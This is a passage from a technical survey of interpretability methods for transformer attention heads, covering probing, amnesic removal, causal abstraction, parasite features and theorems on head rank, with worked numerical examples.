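Htut and colleagues also tested whether further training makes heads agree more closely with the treebank. They fine-tuned one BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical and another to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Neither became much better at parsing whole sentences. The second improved from 48.1% to 63.0% on clauses that serve as subjects, but this is weak evidence. Every percentage in the paper for that relation is a multiple of 1/27, so the test set probably contained 27 examples and the improvement would be four of them.

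### Combining the heads

If different heads handle different relations, a combination of them should parse better than any one. Clark and colleagues tested this by training a small probe on the attention weights of all 144 heads. In the notation used above, with $a^h_{ij}$ for the weight from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $h$, the probability that $i$ attaches to $j$ is

$$p(j \mid i) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{h=1}^{144} w_h\, a^h_{ij} + u_h\, a^h_{ji}\right)$$

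The probe learns only the 288 numbers $w_h$ and $u_h$, which set how much each head counts in each direction. It attached 61% of words correctly, far more than the best single head did.

A second version let the importance of each head depend on the two words, which it represented with GloVe vectors (fixed word vectors that ignore context). The head that tracks determiners could then matter more when one of the words was "the". This version reached 77%. The word vectors account for part of that score, since a small network that received only these vectors and the distance between the words reached 58%. The second version reached only 30% with attention weights from a BERT whose layers were untrained.

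Pimentel and colleagues cite these results as partial support for their suggestion that BERT divides the processing of syntax among its heads, but the results also fit other explanations. Clark and colleagues learned the combination from a treebank, and no component of BERT adds up the attention weights of all 144 heads. The pattern could also arise without any use of grammar as such. Verbs and their objects help to predict each other, so training a model to fill in missing words favors connecting them even if the model never builds a syntax tree.

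### Large weights that change little

A high attention weight does not show that a head affects the output. In 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to [SEP] tokens. Most passages contained two [SEP] tokens out of 128, so evenly spread attention would have given them about 1/64 of the total.

Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to [SEP] when the head's function does not apply, as a way of doing nothing. They doubt that [SEP] collects information about the whole passage that other tokens then use, because over 90% of the attention from [SEP] goes back to the [SEP] markers themselves.

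To test this, they measured how much a small change in each attention weight would change BERT's loss on missing words. From layer 5 onwards, the effect was very small for attention to [SEP]. This supports their explanation, although a gradient predicts only the effect of small changes, not of removing the attention altogether.

A head can put high weight on a token with little effect because its value path is separate from its query-key path. If the value path turns the token's vector into something close to zero, the head adds almost nothing even when 90% of its attention is on that token. Later layers may also not use what the head adds. Clark and colleagues cite studies in which researchers removed many heads with little loss in performance, and they acknowledge that a head that has learned a grammatical relation may not always contribute to a prediction.

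### Reading directions from the query-key matrix

Attention weights show where a head attends, but not which information in the vectors made it attend there. The head's weights can help to answer this. Apart from the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, the score for a pair of tokens is $x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top$. A singular value decomposition rewrites the product of the two matrices as a sum of simple parts:

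$$W_Q W_K^\top = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{score} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)(x_j \cdot v_k)$$

Each $u_k$ is a direction that the head reads from the attending token, and each $v_k$ is the matching direction that it reads from the other token. The strength $\sigma_k$ is the weight on that pair of directions. The number of pairs is at most the head width, which is 64 in BERT.

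Suppose each token's vector has only two numbers, and a head of width 2 has

$$W_Q W_K^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.24 & 0.68 \\ 0.82 & 0.24 \end{pmatrix}$$

The decomposition gives a first pair, $u_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $v_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$, with strength 1. The second pair, $u_2 = (-0.8, 0.6)$ and $v_2 = (0.6, -0.8)$, has strength 0.5. Let "dogs" have the vector (1, 2), "chase" (2, 1) and "cats" (1, −2). The scores from "dogs" are then:

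| Token | From the first pair | From the second pair | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| chase | 1 × 2.2 × 2.2 = 4.84 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 4.92 |
| cats | 1 × 2.2 × (−0.4) = −0.88 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 2.2 = 0.44 | −0.44 |

The first pair produces nearly all of the score for "chase". The vector for "cats" has the same length, but it lies mostly along $v_2$, and the vector for "dogs" has only a small component along the matching direction $u_2$.

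The next step is to find which earlier component supplied the information. Suppose the vector for "dogs" is the sum of its original embedding, (1, 0), and the output of an earlier head, (0, 2). Along $u_1$, the embedding contributes 0.6 and the earlier head contributes 1.6, so the earlier head accounts for 1.6 × 2.2 = 3.52 of the 4.84. Without the earlier head's contribution along $u_1$, the score for "chase" would fall to 1.40 and the score for "cats" would rise to 0.20. If these were the only two tokens available, the attention weight on "chase" would fall from 98% to 70%.

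This method has revealed connections between heads that don't show up when their full matrices are compared. *Talking Heads* (2024) examined pairs of heads already known to interact and found that their full matrices did not reliably match better than those of random heads. After the matrices were decomposed, however, a few parts matched very strongly. One head that detects repeated tokens was connected to a group of later heads mainly through two of its parts.

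The directions in a singular value decomposition are always perpendicular, but a model's features need not be, so one direction can mix several features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* presents another method for dividing the query-key space into interpretable parts, and reports finding parts in large language models that correspond to categories of meaning.

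### Signals between heads

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) used the decomposition to trace attention systematically. Each time a head attends from one token to another, they look for the smallest sets of earlier components and directions that account for it. If those components had not written in those directions, the head would not have attended there. The method builds on their earlier paper *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), which applied the decomposition to GPT-2.

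The softmax makes such tracing difficult because each weight depends on every token's score. Franco and Crovella replace the softmax with relative attention, which is the chosen token's score minus the average score of the others. Relative attention is a sum, so they can divide it among directions and then among components. It is positive for any token that receives more than an equal share of the attention.

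The converse does not hold. If the chosen token has a score of 3 and two others have scores of 5 and −5, its relative attention is 3, but its attention weight is only 12%. The method can therefore give credit to components that raise the relative attention without raising the attention weight much.

Franco and Crovella tested the method on GPT-2 and Gemma-2 2B, using sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went out, Tom gave a key to", which the model should continue with "Ann". The method consistently found small sets of directions. Intervening on the signals in these directions changed the models' performance on the task but barely changed the vectors overall.

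They also found control signals that direct a head's attention to a token, called an attention sink, when the other tokens are not useful to the head. This behaviour resembles the attention to [SEP] in BERT.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, replaced relative attention with the actual softmax weights. They also considered each combination of a component and a direction separately, and removed the most important combinations one by one until the attention weight fell below a threshold. On the task with the two names, these changes reduced the average number of connections from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 Small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. Most of the connections the 2025 method found were therefore unnecessary to explain where the heads attended.

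Most of the remaining signals used only one direction, whereas the attentional probe could use 64. A trained head may still use several in total, since signals from different components, or in different sentences, can use different directions. When Franco and colleagues gave the models the same task in four languages, the components were largely the same but the signals often differed. This fits the earlier point that a trained head, unlike a probe, may have to divide its width among several purposes.

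Franco and colleagues also had a language model write a short description of each signal. They counted a signal as interpretable if a language model acting as judge matched the description to the signal's strongest examples significantly more often than to random text. By this measure, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. The test is lenient, since a vague description can pass it.

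### Pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention scores with features instead of singular vectors. They train sparse autoencoders, which are networks that approximate each vector as a sum of a small number of features from a large learned set. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as the name of an aunt or uncle. If feature $f$ has direction $d_f$ and strength $c_f(i)$ at token $i$, the score becomes

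$$x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top = \sum_{f,g} c_f(i)\,c_g(j)\; d_f W_Q W_K^\top d_g^\top + \text{terms for bias and error}$$

Each term in the sum belongs to a pair of features, one at each token, so researchers can list the pairs that contribute most.

Kamath and colleagues also measure the effect of each head's attention by multiplying the attention weight by how strongly the value path turns a feature at one token into a feature at another. A head that has a high attention weight but nothing to copy, such as one that attends to [SEP], scores low on this measure.

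Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". The relevant heads had high scores for "Sally" because they gave high scores to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from what these heads read at "Sally", the model predicted other typical aunt names instead.

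Producing such effects required intervening on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. It took fewer than half as many when the attention of all other heads was held fixed, possibly because later heads otherwise compensate when earlier ones stop attending. A single head's attention pattern can therefore be a poor guide to how much the model depends on that head.

Attention heads can also compute relations that a tree score would not detect. When the model answers whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and others if they conflict. Replacing the "yellow" feature with "red" in these heads' inputs was enough to change the answer from yes to no. The same heads distinguished correct from incorrect sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23 and 18 + 6 = 23.

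The method leaves important parts of attention unexplained. It accounts for the scores before the softmax, so it does not directly show why a head attended to one token more than others. Researchers must inspect the results by hand to find features that suppress attention to a token. Kamath and colleagues also set aside the effect of position, which should matter if a text mentions several aunts. In a multiple-choice example, they found that heads attended to a "correct answer" feature, but the error terms obscured much of how the model computed that feature.

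The evidence comes from individual prompts in one model, and Kamath and colleagues do not report how often their explanations hold across a larger set of texts. Franco and colleagues have that kind of data for smaller models. On the task with the two names, the signals in GPT-2 depended strongly on the order of the names, while those in Pythia-160M changed with small differences in wording. So a description of what a head computes in one sentence may not apply to another, even when the task is the same.

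## Interventions: whether extractable information is used

Researchers intervene on a network to test whether it depends on a piece of information, because attention weights cannot show this. They run an input up to some layer, remove or replace the information a probe found there, and then run the remaining layers. If the output changes in the way they would expect from losing that information, the network was probably using it.

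Probe scores alone are a poor guide to whether a network uses the information a probe can extract. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained some networks on tasks that required a property, such as verb tense or whether the subject is singular or plural, and others on tasks that did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both, even when the networks had learned their word vectors from scratch.

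### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties from BERT's vectors and measured how well it could still predict words. The method has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors of one layer.
2. Remove the directions the classifier relies on from every vector. For a single direction $\theta$, the cleaned vector is $x' = x - \frac{x\cdot\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta$.
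3. Train a new classifier on the cleaned vectors and repeat, until a new classifier does no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the cleaned vectors to the rest of the network and measure its predictions.

For example, if $x = (2, 1)$ and $\theta = (0.6, 0.8)$, their dot product is 2. Subtracting $2\theta$ from $x$ gives the cleaned vector $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has a dot product of 0 with $\theta$. The removal must be repeated because other directions may carry the same property.

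Removing any part of a vector can make predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. The table gives their results for BERT's last layer when the word to be predicted was hidden, as in BERT's training. Before any removal, BERT predicted 57.0% of words correctly in the data for the first three properties and 57.7% in the data for the others.

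| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 71.2 | 11.4 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 78.3 | 13.2 | 675 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 84.4 | 31.8 | 240 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Named entity | 90.7 | 86.1 | 95 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of phrase | 85.5 | 59.3 | 35 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
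| End of phrase | 83.2 | 58.5 | 52 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

The clearest evidence that the model uses extractable information comes from the 12 part-of-speech tags. Removing the tag information lowered accuracy by 23.7 points, compared with 2.4 for removing random directions. The drop was mainly in function words. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% for determiners, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. In one example, BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate".

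Phrase boundaries are the opposite case. The probes were about 25 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label, but removing the boundary information lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by at most 1.5 points. When the input included the word BERT had to predict, removing this information raised accuracy slightly. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

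The dependency result is uninformative. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 820 directions left nothing, and removing random directions lowered accuracy just as much. With the words visible, removing 738 directions cut accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%, and removing random directions cut it to 12.3%. Removing any 738 directions would have caused most of that loss, but Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency information is important for word prediction.

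Across the six properties, again with the words visible, there was almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and the number of directions removed varied from 22 to 738. The phrase-boundary result is stronger evidence that a high probe score does not mean the network uses the information.

In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its final step. For the 12 part-of-speech tags, accuracy rose to 66.5%, higher than before the removal. They take such recoveries as a sign that the method removes little besides the property. But the true tag of a hidden word is a strong clue to the word, so restoring it could also compensate for unrelated damage.

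When words were hidden, removing the 12 tags did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, but a probe could read the tags accurately only towards the last layers. The network may therefore depend most on a property at a different layer from the one with the best probe score.

### What a linear method leaves behind

Elazar and colleagues write that a network cannot use a property if a probe for it does no better than chance. That would be true of a probe with unlimited computation, but theirs is linear. A linear classifier finds nothing in the XOR example, so their method would remove nothing, even though an attention head could still use the two values.

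Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) write in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* that a property must be extractable for a model to use it. They cite the data processing inequality, which does not hold for the linear V-information they measure.

A removal method, like a probe, has a predictive family. If removing a property has no effect, the network may still use it in a form outside that family. Later layers can also make a removed property linearly readable again. Removing what an attention head could extract about a dependency tree would require a method that acts on pairs of vectors. Elazar and colleagues removed only what a linear classifier could read from single words, and call for non-linear methods.

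### How BERT uses grammatical number

Predicting a word draws on many kinds of information at once, so Lasri and colleagues chose a narrower task that BERT cannot solve without information about grammatical number. They hid the verb in sentences from Wikipedia and checked whether BERT gave the correct form a higher probability than the wrong one. In "The boy that holds the keys … to the movies", "goes" should get a higher probability than "go", even though the plural noun "keys" comes between the subject and the verb.

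They first trained linear probes on nouns, visible verbs and hidden verbs. For nouns and visible verbs, V-information about number was close to its maximum at every layer. For hidden verbs it started at zero, since the placeholder for a hidden word is always the same, and rose to nearly the maximum by the middle layers. The probes for nouns and verbs relied on directions that were roughly opposite in the first six layers and mostly perpendicular after that.

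Lasri and colleagues then removed number information with the method of Elazar and colleagues. Removing the noun directions from the subject, or the hidden-verb directions from the hidden verb, reduced BERT's accuracy. Removing the noun directions from the hidden verb, or the verb directions from the subject, had almost no effect. BERT therefore uses separate encodings of number for nouns and verbs. The result also serves as a control, because it shows that applying the method does not always damage BERT.

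A probe trained on nouns and verbs together also extracted nearly all the information about number. Removing its directions affected the subject but had little effect on the hidden verb. So a probe can do well with an encoding that the network hardly uses at that position.

Removing grammatical number from the subject was harmful only up to layer 8, and removing it from the masked verb was harmful only after layer 9. BERT must therefore copy this information from the subject to the verb in the first eight layers.

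Lasri and colleagues blocked attention between chosen words to find the route the information takes. Blocking it in a single layer had essentially no effect. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject over several layers lowered accuracy by about 10 points, and blocking it only in layers 6 to 10 produced nearly the full drop. Blocking attention from every word to the subject lowered accuracy by up to 40 points, with the largest effect for layers 2 to 8.

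In BERT, most of the information about grammatical number travels indirectly, through other words. A head that matches verbs to their subjects would therefore account for only a small part of how BERT handles agreement, even though it is the obvious place to look. Measuring what one head could extract directly also misses these indirect routes.

### Testing a hypothesis about the computation

Removing information can show that a network needs it, but not what the network computes from it. Causal abstraction tests a specific hypothesis about that computation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose it in *Causal Abstraction* as a common language for research on how neural networks work.

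A network might add two-digit numbers by adding the ones digits, setting a carry to 1 if their sum exceeds 9, and adding the carry to the tens. Let the base input be 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry of 1, and the source input be 18 + 11 = 29, which has a carry of 0. In this algorithm, replacing the base's carry with the source's changes the answer from 91 to 81. If the network works this way, replacing the part of its hidden state that holds the carry with the same part from the source input should also change its answer to 81. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the network gives the predicted answer after the replacement.

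The carry need not correspond to a single number in the hidden state. A method called distributed alignment search therefore learns an invertible map, known as an alignment map. It applies the map to both hidden states, swaps one or more coordinates, and applies the inverse to return to the original space. Training adjusts the map so that the outputs match the algorithm's, while the network's own weights stay fixed. For a linear map and a swap of one coordinate, the new hidden state is

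$$h^{\text{new}} = h^{\text{base}} + \big(r\cdot(h^{\text{source}} - h^{\text{base}})\big)\,w$$

The map reads the difference between the two inputs along the direction $r$ and writes it along $w$. These directions are the same if the map is a rotation, as in the original version of the method, but can differ for other linear maps.

A researcher has to choose which maps to allow, just as a probe's designer chooses a predictive family. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that arbitrary invertible maps can match any network perfectly to any algorithm. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different hidden states and that some hidden state exists for every output.

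The reason resembles the argument that every layer contains the same mutual information. If each hidden state identifies its input, an unrestricted map can compute the algorithm's variable from that input and store it in a separate coordinate. After that coordinate is swapped, the inverse map can return a hidden state that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires, so the map performs the computation attributed to the network.

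Sutter, Minder and colleagues reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. The task was to choose which of two names correctly continues a sentence, as in the example of Ann and Tom. They also found near-perfect maps for the smallest Pythia models, which cannot solve the task. When they used powerful maps in a different task, they no longer saw the differences between layers that earlier researchers had found with rotations.

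The maps needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed, so training does affect how easily the variable can be found with a map. But without the restriction to linear maps, we have no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. The architectural bottleneck principle solves this problem for probes by copying a component's architecture. This doesn't work for alignment maps, because no part of a transformer recodes a vector, swaps in a piece from another input and then reverses the recoding.

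### Parasite features

Restricting the maps to linear ones does not remove the problem. A discriminative direction separates inputs by a feature such as the subject's gender. A steering direction changes the output when the hidden state moves along it, for instance from a singular verb to a plural one. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can connect two such directions even when they are unrelated, which makes it look as though the network computes one property from the other. They call this false connection a parasite feature.

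Their thought experiment starts with a normal language model and adds one neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Suppose a second coordinate controls the verb's number, negative for singular and positive for plural. Let "the man" have the coordinates (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" (1, −0.5).

We now swap along the diagonal between the two axes, $r = w = (0.71, 0.71)$, with "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source. Their states differ by (2, 0), which is 1.41 along the diagonal, so the swap adds (1, 1) to the base. The new state is (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes plural. Gender therefore appears to control the verb, although the model never uses the gender neuron.

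A rotation limits the size of this effect. If both sentences had a verb coordinate of −3, the same swap would raise it only to −2, and the verb would remain singular. A general linear map can read along the gender axis and magnify the difference when it writes along the verb axis.

The main theorem guarantees such a map if there are a discriminative direction and a steering direction that are not parallel, and if the inputs in each group are close enough together along the discriminative direction. A single magnification can then push the hidden state across the steering threshold when the source and base belong to different groups, but not when they belong to the same group. The theorem holds even if the directions are perpendicular and the properties unrelated. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

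The proof also needs the network's ordinary answers to agree with the algorithm's, a premise the theorem does not list. If the source and base are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the network and the algorithm can match after the swap only if they agreed before it.

### Gender and verb number in Pythia-1B

The first experiment used the language model Pythia-1B and a rule that English does not have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others. They compared rotations with a slightly larger family of maps, which apply a rotation and then a linear transformation to only two of the resulting coordinates.

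The larger family gave gender strong control over the verb in many layers, most strongly in layer 4. Rotations had some effect but were less consistent. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best map from the larger family made the target verb form about 17 times more probable relative to the other form, and the best rotation made it about 8 times more probable. In GPT-2 Medium, the increase was about 12 times for both, so rotations may find parasite features too.

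The researchers moved test sentences to points across the two-dimensional plane of the Pythia-1B map and recorded how the output changed. The sentences differed by gender along one diagonal, while the output verb changed along the other. When the researchers repeated the test for ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced the matching verb.

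The rule does not satisfy the unlisted premise, because Pythia-1B normally uses a singular verb for "the woman". The experiment therefore shows that a learned swap can make gender control the verb, but the full rule would fail a strict test of causal abstraction even without a swap.

### The carry in Llama 3.1 8B

Addition avoids this difficulty. Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99% of two-digit sums, and researchers had already proposed that it plausibly uses the carry. Earlier attempts to find the carry with rotations had failed, but the slightly larger family succeeded, with the highest accuracy in layer 20. A researcher might have concluded from this that the carry had been found.

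Other results cast doubt on whether the model adds 10 in this way when there is a carry. The plane had the same geometry as in the gender task, with the inputs separated along one diagonal and the output changing along the other. The same kind of map could also make the carry raise or lower the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible method of addition would add 7 when there is a carry, so the map's success with 10 is weak evidence that the model does so.

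In the third result, removing the plane altogether lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes instead gave an average of 99.12% over ten planes. If the digits are evenly distributed, 45% of sums need a carry, so a model that had lost the carry information should have made far more errors.

The small drop does not prove that the model ignores the plane. Sutter, Yao and colleagues caution that language models can compensate for parts that researchers remove, and they describe the result as strong evidence rather than proof. Compensation cannot explain the results for 1 to 9, however, because those experiments removed nothing. The model could still represent the carry in a non-linear form, so none of these results show that it has no carry.

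Another test used Llama 3.1 8B's judgement of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". A map learned to shift the judgement depending on whether the subject was food or entertainment, which should not affect it. On new words, swaps between the two topics raised the probability of the target judgement relative to the other by a factor of 37 on average.

### Whether such interventions are always misleading

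Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) began the debate by describing interpretability illusions. In their account, a swap combines two directions: one that separates the inputs but does not affect the output, and a dormant one that affects the output but does not normally vary between inputs. They argued that such a swap is misleading because it relies on the network's null space, the directions that have no effect on later computation.

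Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet this definition. They attribute the illusions observed in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions.

An explanation can be correct even if the intervention behind it uses the null space. Suppose a network writes a feature along (0.6, 0.8), and the next layer reads only the first coordinate. The second coordinate lies in the null space, so changing it has no effect on the next layer. A swap along (0.6, 0.8) changes both coordinates, but the explanation is still correct because the network writes the feature in that direction.

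The objection has less force against parasite features, which do not depend on the null space. The problem with them is that the map joins two causally unrelated directions, even if the discriminative direction has a real function elsewhere in the network and the steering direction is active on ordinary inputs. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues define "causally unrelated" only informally. We can tell from grammar whether the directions for gender and verb number are related, but the relation between the two directions is disputed for the carry, so additional tests, such as steering by 7 instead of 10, are essential.

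### Four kinds of evidence about attention heads

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied several tests to the same attention heads. He used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, and short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. Each test supports a different claim about a head:

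- **Necessity:** Setting its output to zero harms one kind of question more than the others.
- **Decodability:** A simple probe can read the kind of question, or the requested operation, from its output.
- **Repair:** After the head's output has been set to zero, restoring the original output undoes the damage in the same prompt.
- **Transfer:** Copying its output from one prompt to another makes the model perform the first prompt's operation.

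Setting five heads in Qwen to zero lowered the log-probability of the correct answer to questions about times by 1.875 nats, about a 6.5-fold drop in probability. The largest drop for any other kind of question was 0.486 nats. For one of these heads, in the first layer, restoring its output at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from zeroing it, whereas restoring its output at the answer repaired only 6%.

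Quirke then copied this head's output from a prompt that asked the model to add times into one that asked it to subtract them. This raised the log-probability of the first prompt's answer by 1.209 nats. In a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, the rise was 1.338 nats. Because the rise also occurred when the operation was the same, the copied output evidently carried general information about the source prompt, such as its answer or format, rather than a specific instruction such as "add".

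None of the heads or sets of heads that passed the repair test at the prompt transferred its operation:

| Model and questions | Heads tested | Damage repaired at the prompt | Change in the source answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | One | 82% | Rose, but no more than in the control |
| Llama, digits | One | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | One | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | Another | 104% | −0.02 |
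| Mistral, dates | One | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | Five | 98% | −0.006 |
| Mistral, comparisons | One | 95% | Broad effect, matched by controls |
| Mistral, comparisons | Five | 83% | Broad effect, matched by controls |

Transfer is a demanding test because a head might help with addition without carrying a signal that means "add", and even a real signal could be outweighed by the second prompt's explicit request to subtract. Quirke's checks support the second possibility. A vector known to represent a comparison task raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt asked for a different task.

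He also trained small transformers to add and subtract single digits and give only the last digit of the result. In one of three training runs, the model developed a compact signal for the operation, and changing that signal overrode the requested operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The models in the other two runs developed no strong signal for the operation. The method can therefore detect a signal that overrides a request, but he tested this on the running sum of vectors in a small model, not on the output of a head in a large one.

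Quirke extended the test to Qwen's running sum of vectors, using questions of the form $(a \pm b) \times c$. A direction in these vectors clearly distinguished addition from subtraction, but adding it during generation never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. With so few attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 10.9%. He found the same for $(a \pm b) + c$.

The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, with 25 questions per type, and most of the results for heads have no confidence intervals. The results show that necessity, decodability and repair do not guarantee transfer, but the models could still have a transferable signal for the operation, perhaps spread over many heads or held in the MLP blocks.

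## Capacity theorems: what the width of an attention head allows

The width of an attention head limits the attention patterns it can produce, whatever its weights are. Researchers can prove such limits without a trained network or labelled data. Some results favour many narrow heads and others favour a few wide ones, because the proofs rest on different assumptions about the inputs.

### The rank of a score matrix

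Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the vectors of $n$ tokens. A head's scores for all pairs of tokens form an $n$-by-$n$ matrix:

$$S = \frac{(XW_Q)(XW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The matrix $(XW_K)^\top$ has $d_h$ rows, and every row of $S$ is a weighted sum of those rows. The rank of $S$, its number of linearly independent rows, is therefore at most the head width $d_h$.

The softmax relaxes this limit only slightly. Each attention weight satisfies $\log a_{ij} = s_{ij} - c_i$, where $c_i$ is the same for the whole row. Subtracting one constant per row can raise the rank by at most 1, so the matrix of log-weights has rank at most $d_h + 1$.

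Suppose we want each of three tokens to attend mostly to itself:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The logarithms of these weights form a matrix of rank 3, but a head of width 1 can produce a matrix of at most rank 2. Every query and key in such a head is a single number. A token gives the most weight to the largest key if its query is positive and to the smallest key if its query is negative, so the token with the middle key never receives the most weight, even from itself.

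A head of width 2 can produce this pattern exactly if the three keys are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, at distance 1 from the centre, and each token's query is 1.96 times its own key.

A width of $n-1$ is enough for any pattern of positive weights over $n$ tokens if their vectors are linearly independent. Subtracting the last column of the log-weights from every column doesn't change the softmax weights, but it makes the last column all zeros, so the rank is at most $n-1$.

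A head needs far less width if each token only has to pick out one other token. With 128 keys spaced evenly around a circle, a head of width 2 can let every token select any key. But neighbouring keys are so close together that the chosen token needs a score of about 4,400 to receive 99% of the weight. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024) cites a proof that a width of about $\log n$ is enough for any pattern in which each token attends to only a few others.

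### The low-rank bottleneck

*Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea that narrow heads are a bottleneck. Its theorem concerns a head as wide as the embedding, the vector for each token. If this width is at least the number of tokens, $n$, and the token vectors are linearly independent, any pattern of positive attention weights can be produced by some choice of $W_Q$ and $W_K$. If the width is less than $n$, there are inputs and patterns for which no choice works.

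To prove the positive half, Bhojanapalli and colleagues choose weights that convert each token's vector into one with a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else. The remaining weights then act as a table with one score for each pair of positions, and the researchers set each score to the logarithm of the desired attention weight.

The example for the negative half has two tokens whose vectors are the single numbers 1 and 0. The second token's query is always 0, so it must give both tokens equal weight. The embedding here is as narrow as the head. If the embedding were wider and the two vectors were linearly independent, a head of width 1 could produce any pattern of positive attention weights over the two tokens.

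The positive half allows different weights for every text, but a real head must use the same weights for all texts. *Nexus* (2025) proves that this restricts the head further. If the maps from vectors to queries and keys could be arbitrary functions, one pair of maps could produce a different low-rank pattern for each of several inputs. A standard head's maps are linear, and one pair of linear maps can fail to do this even when the patterns' log-weights have rank 1.

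Designers usually set the head width to the embedding width divided by the number of heads, so adding heads makes each one narrower. Bhojanapalli and colleagues propose setting it to the length of the text instead, regardless of the number of heads. They tested this on 24-layer BERT models trained mostly on texts of 128 tokens. They evaluated the models on SQuAD, a question-answering test, and MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

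| Embedding width | Heads | Head width | Parameters (millions) | SQuAD (F1) | MNLI (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 | 128 | 336 | 90.89 | 85.0 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 336 | 90.61 | 84.5 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 32 | 336 | 90.45 | 84.4 |
| 512 | 8 | 128 | 168 | 89.60 | 83.5 |
| 512 | 16 | 128 | 218 | 90.43 | 83.9 |
| 512 | 32 | 128 | 319 | 90.95 | 84.9 |

Under the usual rule, narrowing the heads from 128 to 32 lowered the SQuAD score by only 0.44 points. Adding heads while keeping their width at 128 helped, but it also nearly doubled the number of parameters. The largest of these fixed-width models had half the embedding width of the best standard model and did about as well, which was useful because Bhojanapalli and colleagues wanted smaller embeddings.

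The rank limit explains only part of these results. With 8 heads and an embedding width of 512, widening the heads from 128 to 256 raised the SQuAD score from 89.60 to 90.33, although 128 was already enough for most of the training texts. In a language-modelling test with texts of up to 256 tokens, models with heads of width 32, far narrower than the proposed rule requires, outperformed standard models with larger embeddings. The rule is also impractical for long texts, since a text of 100,000 tokens would need heads of width 100,000.

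### How many relations a layer can store

The rank limit applies to one text at a time, and it does not constrain a head of width 64 on an average English sentence of 15 words. The same weights must also work for every combination of tokens the head might receive, which is a harder requirement.

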